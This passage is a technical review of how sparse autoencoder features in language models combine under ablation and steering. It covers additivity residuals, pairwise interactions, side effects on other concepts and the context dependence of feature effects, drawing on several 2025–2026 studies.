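The behaviours are simple tasks that a model completes with a single token: repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, completing a factual statement, and answering a greater-than question. A sixth is indirect object identification, in which the model must name the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". For most behaviours, $g$ is the difference between the scores (logits) of the right token and a wrong one. The main results come from Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

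### The first-order residual

The measure of failure is the share of the variation in $g$ that even the best first-order model misses:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_{a_1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a_1(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[g(S)]}$$

The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is 0 if the effects add up exactly and 1 if the single-feature terms predict no better than the average response does. Replacing $a_1$ with $a_2$ gives the second-order residual, $\mathrm{SAR}_2$.

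The first theorem in the paper connects this residual to interactions. Let $u_i$ be $+1$ when feature $i$ is in the subset and $-1$ when it is not, and for a group $B$ of features let $u_B$ be the product of their $u_i$. Any response can then be written as

$$g(S) = \sum_B c_B\, u_B(S), \qquad c_B = 2^{-|B|}\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta_B g]$$

For a single feature, $\Delta_B g$ is the change in $g$ from adding it. For a pair it is the interaction $I$ defined earlier, and for a larger group it is the part of the joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. The average runs over random choices of the remaining features. Under coin-flip sampling the terms are uncorrelated, so their squares add up to the variance, and

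$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\sum_{|B| \ge 2} c_B^2}{\sum_{|B| \ge 1} c_B^2}$$

The first-order residual is therefore the share of the variance that comes from interactions of any size.

With only two features, this becomes a formula that can be worked by hand. Let $m_1$ be the effect of the first feature averaged over the cases with and without the second, and $m_2$ the same for the second feature. Then

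$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{I^2}{4m_1^2 + 4m_2^2 + I^2}$$

Suppose the response is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The interaction is $3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$. Each feature adds 1 when the other is absent and 2 when it is present, so $m_1 = m_2 = 1.5$. The variance over the four subsets is $19/16$. The interaction contributes $1/16$ to that variance, so the residual is $(1/16)/(19/16) = 1/19$.

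| Response | Neither | First | Second | Both | Sum of solo effects | Joint effect | First-order residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild boost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1/19 (0.05) |
| both needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| either suffices (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| exactly one (exclusive or) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Output B in the yellow shovel example corresponds to the AND row. The sum of the solo effects is too low for one of AND and OR and too high for the other, but both have the same residual because squaring removes the sign of the interaction.

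### Why a small residual does not license adding up solo effects

In the top row, a first-order model leaves only 5 percent of the variance unexplained, yet the joint effect exceeds the sum of the solo effects by half. The two numbers differ because the first-order model is fitted, so its slope for each feature is 1.5, the average of the effects 1 and 2, whereas a researcher who adds one feature to an empty state measures 1. Ablating one feature at a time from the full state gives 2 for each, and their sum of 4 exceeds the true joint effect of 3.

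The gap can widen with the number of features. If 16 features each contribute 1 alone, and every pair contributes an extra 0.1 when both are present, the solo effects sum to 16. The 120 pairs add 12, so the joint effect is 28, which is 75 percent more. The effects of ablating each feature separately from the full state sum to 40. The first-order residual is only 0.006, because random subsets usually contain about half of the features and the fitted slope includes the average boost from the others. This example is deliberately unfavourable, since all of its interactions have the same sign. In a real model, positive and negative interactions would partly cancel. Still, a researcher cannot determine from the residual alone which case applies.

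What a small residual does support is a claim about order. Take two random subsets and ask which of them gives the larger response. Ma and colleagues define the ordering error of a fitted model as

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta g)^2\, \mathbf 1\{\Delta g\, \Delta a \le 0\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

where $\Delta g$ is the true difference between the two responses and $\Delta a$ the predicted one. It counts the pairs of subsets that the model puts in the wrong order or wrongly ties, and gives more weight to pairs that differ a lot. Their second theorem states that for the best first-order model, $\mathcal{E}$ is at most $\mathrm{SAR}_1$. If the true difference is 2 and the model predicts 0 or less, it is wrong about that difference by at least 2, so large ordering mistakes require large prediction errors. The bound is often loose. In the AND row the best first-order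 model makes no ordering mistake at all, although its residual is a third.

### Small residuals, mostly between pairs

The median residual was positive in all 57 settings (combinations of model, behaviour and layer). This kind of estimate can't be negative, so positive medians are weak evidence of interaction without a control. The control replaced the rest of the network with a linear readout of the edited hidden state, which forces the effects to add up. The largest median in the control was about $10^{-13}$, which is rounding error, so the fitting did not create the interactions found in the real settings.

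Many of them are small. At the layer used for the main comparison in each of the three larger models, the medians ranged from 0.015, for indirect objects in Mistral, to 0.082, for pronouns in Llama. The first-order model also put the held-out subsets in nearly the right order. Its rank fidelity, which is 1 when the predicted and true orders match, averaged 0.9782 over the 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

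Adding pairs raised the average to 0.9959, with an improvement in all 18. It also reduced the average sign error from 9 percent to 5 percent. Sign error is the share of held-out subsets for which a model wrongly predicts whether the response is above or below that of the full set. Having more coefficients does not alone explain the gain, because when Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three, the ordering was worse than with pairs in every combination. Pairs typically accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the first-order residual, but only 28 percent for greater-than questions in Gemma.

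First-order predictions are also worse on some prompts than the averages suggest. For Llama, rank fidelity was 0.929 on the 10% of prompts with the largest residuals and 0.979 on the 10% with the smallest.

Each prompt needs its own pairwise fit, which takes a few hundred partial runs of the model. With 160 fitting subsets instead of 256, the pairwise model outperformed the first-order one in only 9 of the 18 combinations, presumably because 160 data points barely determine 137 coefficients. Repeating the random sampling five times typically changed a prompt's first-order residual by 14 percent, so small differences between residuals should not be taken seriously. Rank fidelity changed by less than half a percent.

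Fitting each prompt separately also avoids a problem for most uses of features, which is that a feature's effect changes with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measured how the downstream effect of a single feature varies across contexts in Gemma 2 2B, and found that the effects rarely share one direction. Features for factual attributes were more regular than the rest, but even their effects typically spanned several output directions. Researchers therefore can't measure a feature's solo effect on one set of prompts and use it in a sum on another, even if the effects within each prompt are perfectly additive.

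Whether effects add up also depends on how the output is measured. They are more likely to add up in logit differences than in cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, because cross-entropy applies a further nonlinearity to the logits. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split each feature's contribution into a part along the dominant direction of the hidden states and a part at right angles to it, and removed the parts separately. Summed over 50 features in Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of removing the two parts came to 0.727 nats (the unit of cross-entropy), while removing whole features gave 0.825. In Pythia-6.9B the corresponding sums were 2.231 and 1.992. So even for two parts of the same feature, the separate effects can fail to add up to the joint effect. Here their sum was about 12 percent too low in Llama and 12 percent too high in Pythia.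 Errors of opposite sign can cancel in these totals, so the discrepancy may be larger for individual features.

### Comparison with rotated coordinates

A low residual might not be due to the SAE. If the later layers respond almost linearly to these edits, the effects would be nearly additive however the same vector was split into 16 pieces. To check this, Ma and colleagues used random rotations to split the combined contribution of the 16 features into 16 new pieces. Each piece is a mixture of the original contributions, and together the pieces span the same subspace and sum to the same total.

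With three features, one such rotation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= \tfrac23 q_1 + \tfrac23 q_2 - \tfrac13 q_3\\
p_2 &= -\tfrac13 q_1 + \tfrac23 q_2 + \tfrac23 q_3\\
p_3 &= \tfrac23 q_1 - \tfrac13 q_2 + \tfrac23 q_3
\end{aligned}
$$

where $q_i = z_i d_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. Adding the three lines gives $q_1 + q_2 + q_3$, so the full state is unchanged. If the rest of the network were affine, both sets of pieces would have a residual of zero.

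The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated pieces in all 18 comparisons, each based on 100 prompts with eight rotations per prompt. In a typical comparison, their residual was about half that of the rotated pieces. One of the largest gaps was for subject–verb agreement in Mistral, where the residual was 0.0218 with SAE features and 0.1196 with rotated pieces. But for greater-than questions in Mistral, the two were almost equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features had a lower residual than the median rotation on only 54 percent of prompts.

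This is fairly good evidence that SAE features are better units for predicting joint effects than arbitrary directions in the same subspace. It is weaker evidence that they are the units the model uses, because random rotations are a weak baseline and a different dictionary might do better still. The rotated pieces may also do worse because they produce unnatural hidden states, to which later layers may respond less predictably. In the example, removing $p_1$ from the full state leaves one third of $q_1$, one third of $q_2$ and four thirds of $q_3$, so the third feature is stronger than it was on the original prompt. Keeping only $p_1$ leaves a negative amount of $q_3$, which an SAE cannot express because its activations are never negative.

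Another advantage comes from switching features only on and off. Suppose the response is $x^2 + y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the strengths of two features. When each strength is either 0 or 1, their effects add exactly, even though doubling a feature's strength would quadruple its effect. The effects of mixtures of the two directions generally do not add, because the curvature then appears as interaction. The experiment can therefore find perfect additivity among features whose effects are far from proportional to their strength.

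### Later layers and gentler edits

Interactions have to arise between the edited layer and the output, so we expect fewer of them when fewer layers remain. On simple copying, the median residual fell at later layers in six of the seven models that Ma and colleagues tested. It fell from 0.112 at layer 9 of Gemma 3 4B to 0.012 at layer 29, and from 0.177 at layer 8 of Mistral to 0.020 at layer 24. In Pythia-70M, it fell to 0.0007 at the last of the model's six layers.

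The exception was Llama, where the residual rose from 0.200 to 0.256. For greater-than questions, its residual fell from 0.32 at layer 8 to 0.13 at layer 16 and 0.06 at layer 21, then rose to 0.21 at layer 27 for unclear reasons.

Part of the decline also appears with rotated pieces, which suggests that this part comes from the remaining network rather than from better SAEs in later layers. SAE features still had lower residuals than rotated pieces in all 33 comparisons across layers. The layer can matter more than the coordinates for getting effects to add up. For copying in Mistral, moving from layer 8 to layer 24 reduced the residual by a factor of nine, while using SAE features instead of rotated pieces at layer 24 reduced it by a factor of about 2.5. However, additivity near the output is less informative, because the model has already done most of the combining by then.

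Smaller edits also bring the response closer to additive. The standard procedure removes about half of the 16 strongest features at once, which can change the hidden state a lot. In nine combinations of model and behaviour, Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed feature's contribution. The first-order residual fell in eight of the nine, as expected of a smooth function, which is closer to linear over smaller changes. They also tried keeping each feature with a probability of 75 percent rather than 50, and accounting for pairs of features still improved the ranking in all nine.

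Including more features had the opposite effect. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B, going from the 6 strongest features to the 20 strongest raised the median residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for greater-than questions, from 0.055 to 0.069 for indirect objects, and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. These increases are moderate, with no sharp change at the 16 features used elsewhere. But 20 features at one position are a small part of what the model uses to answer. The test leaves more weakly active features in place, and these can affect the output more than strongly active ones. It also doesn't measure interactions between features at different tokens or layers, which an explanation of a whole answer usually involves.

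### Good reconstruction does not predict additive effects

Researchers often choose between SAEs by how accurately they rebuild the hidden state. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B to see whether that accuracy also predicts additivity. For each of three behaviours, they took 1,800 pairs of SAE and prompt and correlated the first-order model's errors with two properties of each pair, the first-order residual and the share of the hidden state's variance that the SAE fails to rebuild.

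| Behaviour | Residual and sign error | Unexplained variance and sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Indirect object | 0.40 | −0.01 |

The correlations in the middle column are partly built in, because the residual and the sign error both measure the same fitted model's errors. The near-zero correlations in the right column are more interesting because they show that better reconstruction of the hidden state did not make the joint effects of an SAE's strongest features easier to predict from single-feature terms.

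The experiment's design helps explain this result. Every subset keeps the full reconstruction error, so whatever an SAE fails to rebuild is present in all the runs and cannot directly cause a wrong prediction. Keeping the error avoids breaking the model, as deleting it did for Marks and colleagues and in a subject–verb agreement circuit of Gemma 2 2B described in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. But the experiment therefore compares effects only when the error is present. An SAE could have a low additivity residual even if much of the relevant information is in the error.

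### Adding features that were not there

Ablation studies remove features that the model activated on its own. Steering usually adds features that were weak or absent, often at several layers, so additivity under ablation need not carry over. Ma and colleagues tested whether it does, using steering directions from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). *CorrSteer* selects features whose activation during generation correlates with correct answers. The basic version of the method takes the best feature from each layer and adds its decoder direction, scaled by the feature's average activation on correct answers.

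For Llama 3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues took the 16 directions with the highest correlations on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. Each direction came from a different layer between 12 and 30. They sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and ran each on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects. The response $g(S)$ was Llama's accuracy when it answered without writing out its reasoning. They fitted their models of $g(S)$ on half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

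| Measure on the held-out combinations | First-order model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation missed | 0.6424 | 0.3891 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |
| Ordering error | 0.1444 | 0.0606 |

A model that gives each direction one fixed effect therefore leaves almost two thirds of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Adding terms for pairs of directions helps a lot, but the ranking is still much worse than in the ablation experiments.

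These results don't establish that adding features is inherently less additive than removing them, because several other things changed at the same time. The directions act at 16 layers in sequence, so each later one is added to a state that the earlier ones have already altered. The effect is also measured by accuracy instead of a logit difference. Accuracy changes only when a different option gets the highest score, so two directions that are each too weak to change an answer alone can change it together, as in the AND row of the earlier table, even if the logits respond additively.

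The individual effects may also have been weak. A stricter version of Cho and colleagues' method keeps a feature only if steering with it improves on the unsteered model. For MMLU-Pro on Llama, this check kept 5 of 31 layers. If the same selection applies here, at least 11 of the 16 directions failed the check. The residual is a share of the total variation, so when the individual effects are near zero, even modest interactions make the residual large.

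Results varied by subject. Engineering had a first-order residual of 0.22 and a rank fidelity of 0.87, while chemistry and physics had residuals above 0.9, which means that the single effects predicted almost nothing. Adding pair terms raised the rank fidelity for chemistry from 0.32 to 0.71 but lowered it for law, mathematics, economics and engineering. With unlimited data, pair terms can't make the best fit worse, so the declines are a sign of overfitting. This is unsurprising, because 137 coefficients were estimated from accuracies on only 100 questions.

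The number of directions mattered more than it did under ablation. In a smaller run with 384 combinations, the first-order residual was 0.26 for 6 directions, 0.50 for 8 and 0.66 for 10, then varied between 0.58 and 0.81 for larger sets. For 16 directions this run gave 0.78 rather than 0.64, so the exact values are uncertain, but the increase from 6 to 10 is large. The paper's abstract also claims gains from pairwise models on five benchmarks, but the text gives such results only for MMLU-Pro.

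The effect of combined steering directions also cannot simply be extrapolated from one overall strength to another. When Cho and colleagues scaled all their steering directions for Gemma 2 2B up and down together, the share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 46 percent without steering to 60 percent at normal strength. It stayed at 60 percent at one and a half times that strength, then fell to 7.5 percent at double strength.

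### Doses and overlap in combined steering

Comparing joint with single steering also requires deciding what to hold constant, because the length of the summed vector depends on the angle between the vectors. If two steering vectors of length 1 point in similar directions, their sum has a length close to 2, and if they point in nearly opposite directions, its length is close to 0. In *ORBIT* (2026), the tone vectors for "concise" and "expert" at one layer of a model have a cosine of −0.45, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46. If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair moves the hidden state by only 0.55 along each vector, and adding the second pair moves it by 1.46.

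*ORBIT* treats this as a reason not to add vectors, but overlap alone, as in the yellow shovel example, violates selectivity, not additivity. Overlap also violates additivity when the combined push is large enough to move the hidden state into a range where later layers respond differently. Some experiments therefore match the total length of the push instead of the strength per feature, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does in one comparison where it suppresses a set of features jointly.

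The same distinction matters for the best evidence on combining ordinary steering vectors, which are differences between average hidden states rather than SAE features. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built these vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector's strength separately, combined the vectors in several ways, and had a language model score each trait and the text's coherence from 0 to 100.

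With two vectors applied at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the method and the model. Some of the drop occurs because two of the methods average the vectors, which halves the strength of each, so we would expect lower scores even if the effects were perfectly additive. Another method applies each vector at its own layer and at full strength, but its scores still fell by 27 points in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Its coherence dropped to 41 and 48, far below the threshold of 75 that Subbiah and colleagues use for acceptable text.

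That loss could come from an interaction or from one vector directly suppressing the other's trait. To tell them apart, one would have to measure how each vector alone affects the other trait, then check whether those effects explain the joint score. With up to four vectors, trait expression fell further under every method, and most methods left little or none of it at four. But coherence rose with the number of traits when the vectors were scaled to equal length and averaged, probably because the model received a weaker push. The mean of several vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than any of them. A strength tuned for two vectors is then too low for four, so the combination has to be retuned each time a trait is added.

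## Whether steering one feature leaves other concepts alone

Direct side effects are easier to separate from interactions when the text's concepts are known. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both for SAE features in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences whose concepts they controlled.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues' grammar generates short English sentences and labels each one for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. The four concepts vary independently by default, but the researchers could also correlate two values, mainly science and positive sentiment, at any level from 0 to 1.

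They trained several types of SAE on about 383,000 of these sentences, using hidden states from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most of the SAEs, including the ReLU and TopK ones, used the middle layer. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the hidden states of two sentences, used the last layer.

The first measures concern only the code. A classifier predicts each concept from the SAE's features, which gives a table of the importance $M_{ij}$ of feature $i$ for concept $j$. Disentanglement describes how a feature's importance is divided among concepts, and completeness describes how a concept's importance is divided among features:

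$$D_i = 1 - H(\text{row } i \text{ of } M), \qquad C_j = 1 - H(\text{column } j \text{ of } M)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the row or column, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. A feature that matters for only one concept has $D_i = 1$, and one that matters equally for two of four concepts has $D_i = 0.5$. $C_j$ is 1 when only one feature matters for the concept.

In every type of SAE, most features responded to one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. Accuracy generally improved as that limit rose to about ten, and with the ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

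These results suggest that steering one feature might be too weak to control a concept fully, but should at least not affect other concepts.

### Steering one concept moves the others

To test this, Mueller and colleagues took each concept value, such as science or past tense, and chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on a probe for that value at the model's last layer. They set the feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, kept the reconstruction error, and used last-layer probes to see how all the concepts changed.

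Let $E_{ij}$ be the absolute change in the log-probability of value $j$ when the feature for value $i$ is steered. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_j E_{ij}}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_j E_{ji}}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the *other* concepts. Making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news, so that change doesn't count against the feature. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects that other concepts' features have on it.

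The table gives the mean scores at a correlation of 0.1, with the highest score in brackets. The last column, discussed below, is for steering two features at once.

| SAE and model | Independence | Selectivity | $R^2$ for pairs (domain, sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Pythia | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.89) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| ReLU, Gemma | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.93, 1.00 |
| TopK, Pythia | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.27 (0.74) | 1.00, 1.00 |
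| TopK, Gemma | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.99, 0.98 |
| SSAE, Pythia | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.33 (0.85) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| SSAE, Gemma | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.30 (0.75) | 1.00, 1.00 |

A feature with a selectivity of 0.25 has side effects that add up to four times its intended effect. That total covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is only about half the size of the intended one. The score also counts some side effects more than once, since a shift from present to past changes the probability of both. Still, even the most selective feature of the ReLU SAE on Gemma, with a selectivity of 1.16, had side effects totalling 86 percent of its intended effect.

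In one of their examples, steering Gemma towards science made its story more scientific, but also sadder as a side effect. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time," with an anecdote about a box of pencils. With steering, it wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder.

Correlated training data do not seem to be the main cause. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 left the mean selectivity of the ReLU SAE on Gemma at 0.25. Low sparsity also cannot be the only cause. About half of the ReLU SAEs' entries were active at once on Gemma, but the TopK SAE had fewer than 1 percent of its entries active and got the same mean scores.

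The strength of the edit is a more serious concern, because steering at five times a feature's highest activation may produce hidden states unlike any in the probes' training data. The probes do not normally confuse the concepts, since on ordinary sentences each one detected its own concept and performed at chance on the others. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the side effects comes from the size of the edit alone.

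### Additive effects can be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features together and compared the change in a concept's log-odds with the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone. The two agreed closely, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. They call this property disjointness, but this report calls it additivity.

The invented effects below are additive but, as with the yellow shovel, not selective:

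| Feature steered | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "science" | +4 | +3 |
| "positive" | +1 | +5 |
| both | +5 | +8 |

The last row is the exact sum of the other two, so the two features don't interact. Yet the "science" feature moves sentiment almost as much as it moves science, so its selectivity is only $4/3$. The science concept is fairly independent, at $4/1$, because the "positive" feature hardly affects it.

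The additivity doesn't establish that the features act on separate subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they do. Overlapping directions can have additive effects too. Even steering twice along the same direction would pass the test if the later layers responded linearly.

However, additivity does make side effects easier to correct. Suppose we want to raise science by 4 without changing sentiment, and the effects in the table are proportional to the steering strength. The strengths $a$ and $b$ of the two features must satisfy

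$$4a + b = 4, \qquad 3a + 5b = 0$$

which gives $a \approx 1.18$ and $b \approx -0.71$. We would push slightly harder on "science" and subtract some of "positive". With strong interactions, this simple calculation would fail. It also requires the numbers in the table to hold for the prompt at hand, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging.

### Two features and a linear probe

An $R^2$ of 0.93 leaves 7 percent of the variation unexplained, which is within the range of the main residuals Ma and colleagues found when they measured interactions by ablation. It differs much more from their combined steering experiment, where the residual was 64 percent.

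Part of the difference comes from the number of features. Two features form one pair, while 16 form 120. Suppose every single-feature term in the response has the same size $c_1$ and every pair term the same size $c_2$. For $K$ features, the ratio of the variance from pairs to the variance from single features is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 K(K-1)\,c_2^2}{K c_1^2} = \frac{K-1}{2}\cdot\frac{c_2^2}{c_1^2}$$

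This is 15 times as large for 16 features as for two, so an interaction that makes up 0.5 percent of the variance in a pair would correspond to about 7 percent in a set of 16. The growth was slower in Ma and colleagues' ablation experiments, probably because the features they added to the larger sets were weaker.

The log-odds from a linear probe depend linearly on the last hidden state, so interactions can arise only in the layers between the edit and the probe. If the SSAEs are steered at the last layer, where Mueller and colleagues trained them, there are no such layers, and linearity alone guarantees an $R^2$ of 1.00. The middle-layer results are more informative because about half of Gemma's layers lie between the edit and the probe. Ma and colleagues measured their steering by the model's overall response to 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions instead of with a linear probe.

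$R^2$ can also be high despite an interaction when one feature dominates. If the science feature moves the science probe by anything from 0 to 40 and the sentiment feature moves it by 1, the sum of their separate effects will predict the joint effect well even if the interaction is also 1. Mueller and colleagues' results are good evidence that pairs of features have nearly additive effects on simple linear measures of concepts, but weak evidence about what 16 features do to a model's answers.

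### Features that detect and features that act

Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated effects because the feature that best detects a concept is often poor at producing it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two roles separately for 100 randomly chosen features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how probable the highest-ranked token from the list becomes when the neutral prompt "In my experience," is run with the feature raised sharply.

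Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and few features scored high on both. One feature from layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Steering with it did nothing at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model mostly repeated the word "school". Steering with a feature from layer 22 that has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

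Removing features with low output scores improves SAE steering scores, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. With their strictest filter, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the benchmark's published results. Their own unfiltered runs scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved on those by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

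*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering across several steering methods and tasks.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, put numbers on the gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Their tasks included capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. Researchers commonly find features by how their activations vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a prediction by fitting a linear probe, whose coefficient says how much the log-probability of the right answer should change when a feature's reading rises by one unit. They compared it with the attribution, the effect that the model's gradient predicts for an edit $\Delta(h)$:

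$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^{\top}\, \nabla g(h)\big]$$

For features selected by a standard discovery method, the attribution was typically 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the probe coefficient. The attribution almost exactly matched the measured effect of small steering steps, so the probe coefficient typically overstated that effect by a factor of 20 or more.

When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below chance because it often predicted no change, which counted as an error. It reads only the last token, and many of the features were active only on earlier tokens.

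A feature can predict an output without affecting it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly, but steering that number does not change the output. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the hidden state in a direction that ordinary prompts never move it, we cannot determine even the sign of the edit's effect from activations and outputs alone, unless we assume more about how the model responds.

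The gradient provides the missing information only for small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount matched to a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that amount, it was wrong by more than half for most features. Mueller and colleagues steered at a similar multiple, so the features they chose by gradient may not have been the best at that strength.

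Gradients of single features also cannot reveal every interaction. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proves this for the case where two components have an effect only together, as in the AND row of the earlier table. Taking more single-component measurements does not help, because none of them contains the joint term.

### Forecasting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) used 300 features in each of four models to test whether statistics that take little compute can predict which features will steer without side effects. Such predictions would help researchers choose among thousands of candidate features without trying them all.

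Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token in a range of contexts and measured stability and collateral. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the logit change in one context and the mean logit change over all contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the logit change. The predictors included how many other decoder directions are close to the feature's own, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction maps onto output tokens.

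A regression on these statistics ranked unseen features moderately well. For the raw number of later features that moved, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan then picked groups of 25 to 32 features that the regression predicted to be clean or messy, and steered them in new contexts:

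| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209, 0.281 |

The features predicted to steer cleanly were better on both measures only in GPT-2. The largest reduction in collateral effects was about a quarter, in Llama. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so anyone who wants to screen features this way has to steer a few hundred in their own model first.

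Collateral is an imperfect measure of side effects. If steering a "shovel" feature activates another "shovel" feature four layers later, that counts as collateral, although it is presumably how the steering works. A feature could also have low collateral and still change the wrong concept.

### The same feature in different contexts

Stability was only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, even for the features predicted to be clean. In these models, a feature's effect in any one context has little in common with its average effect.

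*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examines this variation in more detail for three types of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The experimenters removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in all the output logits each time. For $n$ contexts with changes $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, they computed the average cosine over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

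A value near 1 means the feature pushes the output in the same direction every time, as a simple steering direction should. When a feature did not do this, the researchers checked for other regular patterns, such as opposite effects along one line or effects confined to a few dimensions.

The comparison covered two kinds of features, the first of which helps determine which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features of this kind with enough usable contexts, only 25 had effects with one consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the type of sparse autoencoder, had effects with some other low-dimensional structure.

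The second kind of feature is active when the model carries out an operation on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying a rule. Only 3 of 239 had a consistent direction. Most of the others had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the categories. These features do affect the model's performance. In one task, which required inferring a label from trigger words, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing random sets of similarly active features left it at 94 percent on average.

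We should expect a feature that helps the model copy to change the logits inconsistently, because it should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. It could be perfectly selective for copying and still have no fixed direction in the output. For such features, we would have to measure whether the copying succeeds, rather than which words become more likely.

The country features are a bigger problem for steering, because we might expect a fact to have similar effects wherever it appears. The exact counts depend on strict cutoffs for each category and come from one layer of one small model.

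## Single features, redundant features and groups of features

Single country features have inconsistent effects in Gemma 2 2B, but Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled the model's answers about countries by changing groups of features across many layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, they could also change two groups at once and get the answer to a question that was not in the prompt. This is the strongest evidence so far that SAE features combine causally, at least for questions with two separable parts.

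### Groups of features that activate together

Deng and colleagues start with a prompt that gives three examples and ends in "The capital city of China is". At every layer, they keep each feature that is among the five most active on at least one token. They link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt have a correlation above 0.9. They then delete features that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large corpus, because these are too general to interpret.

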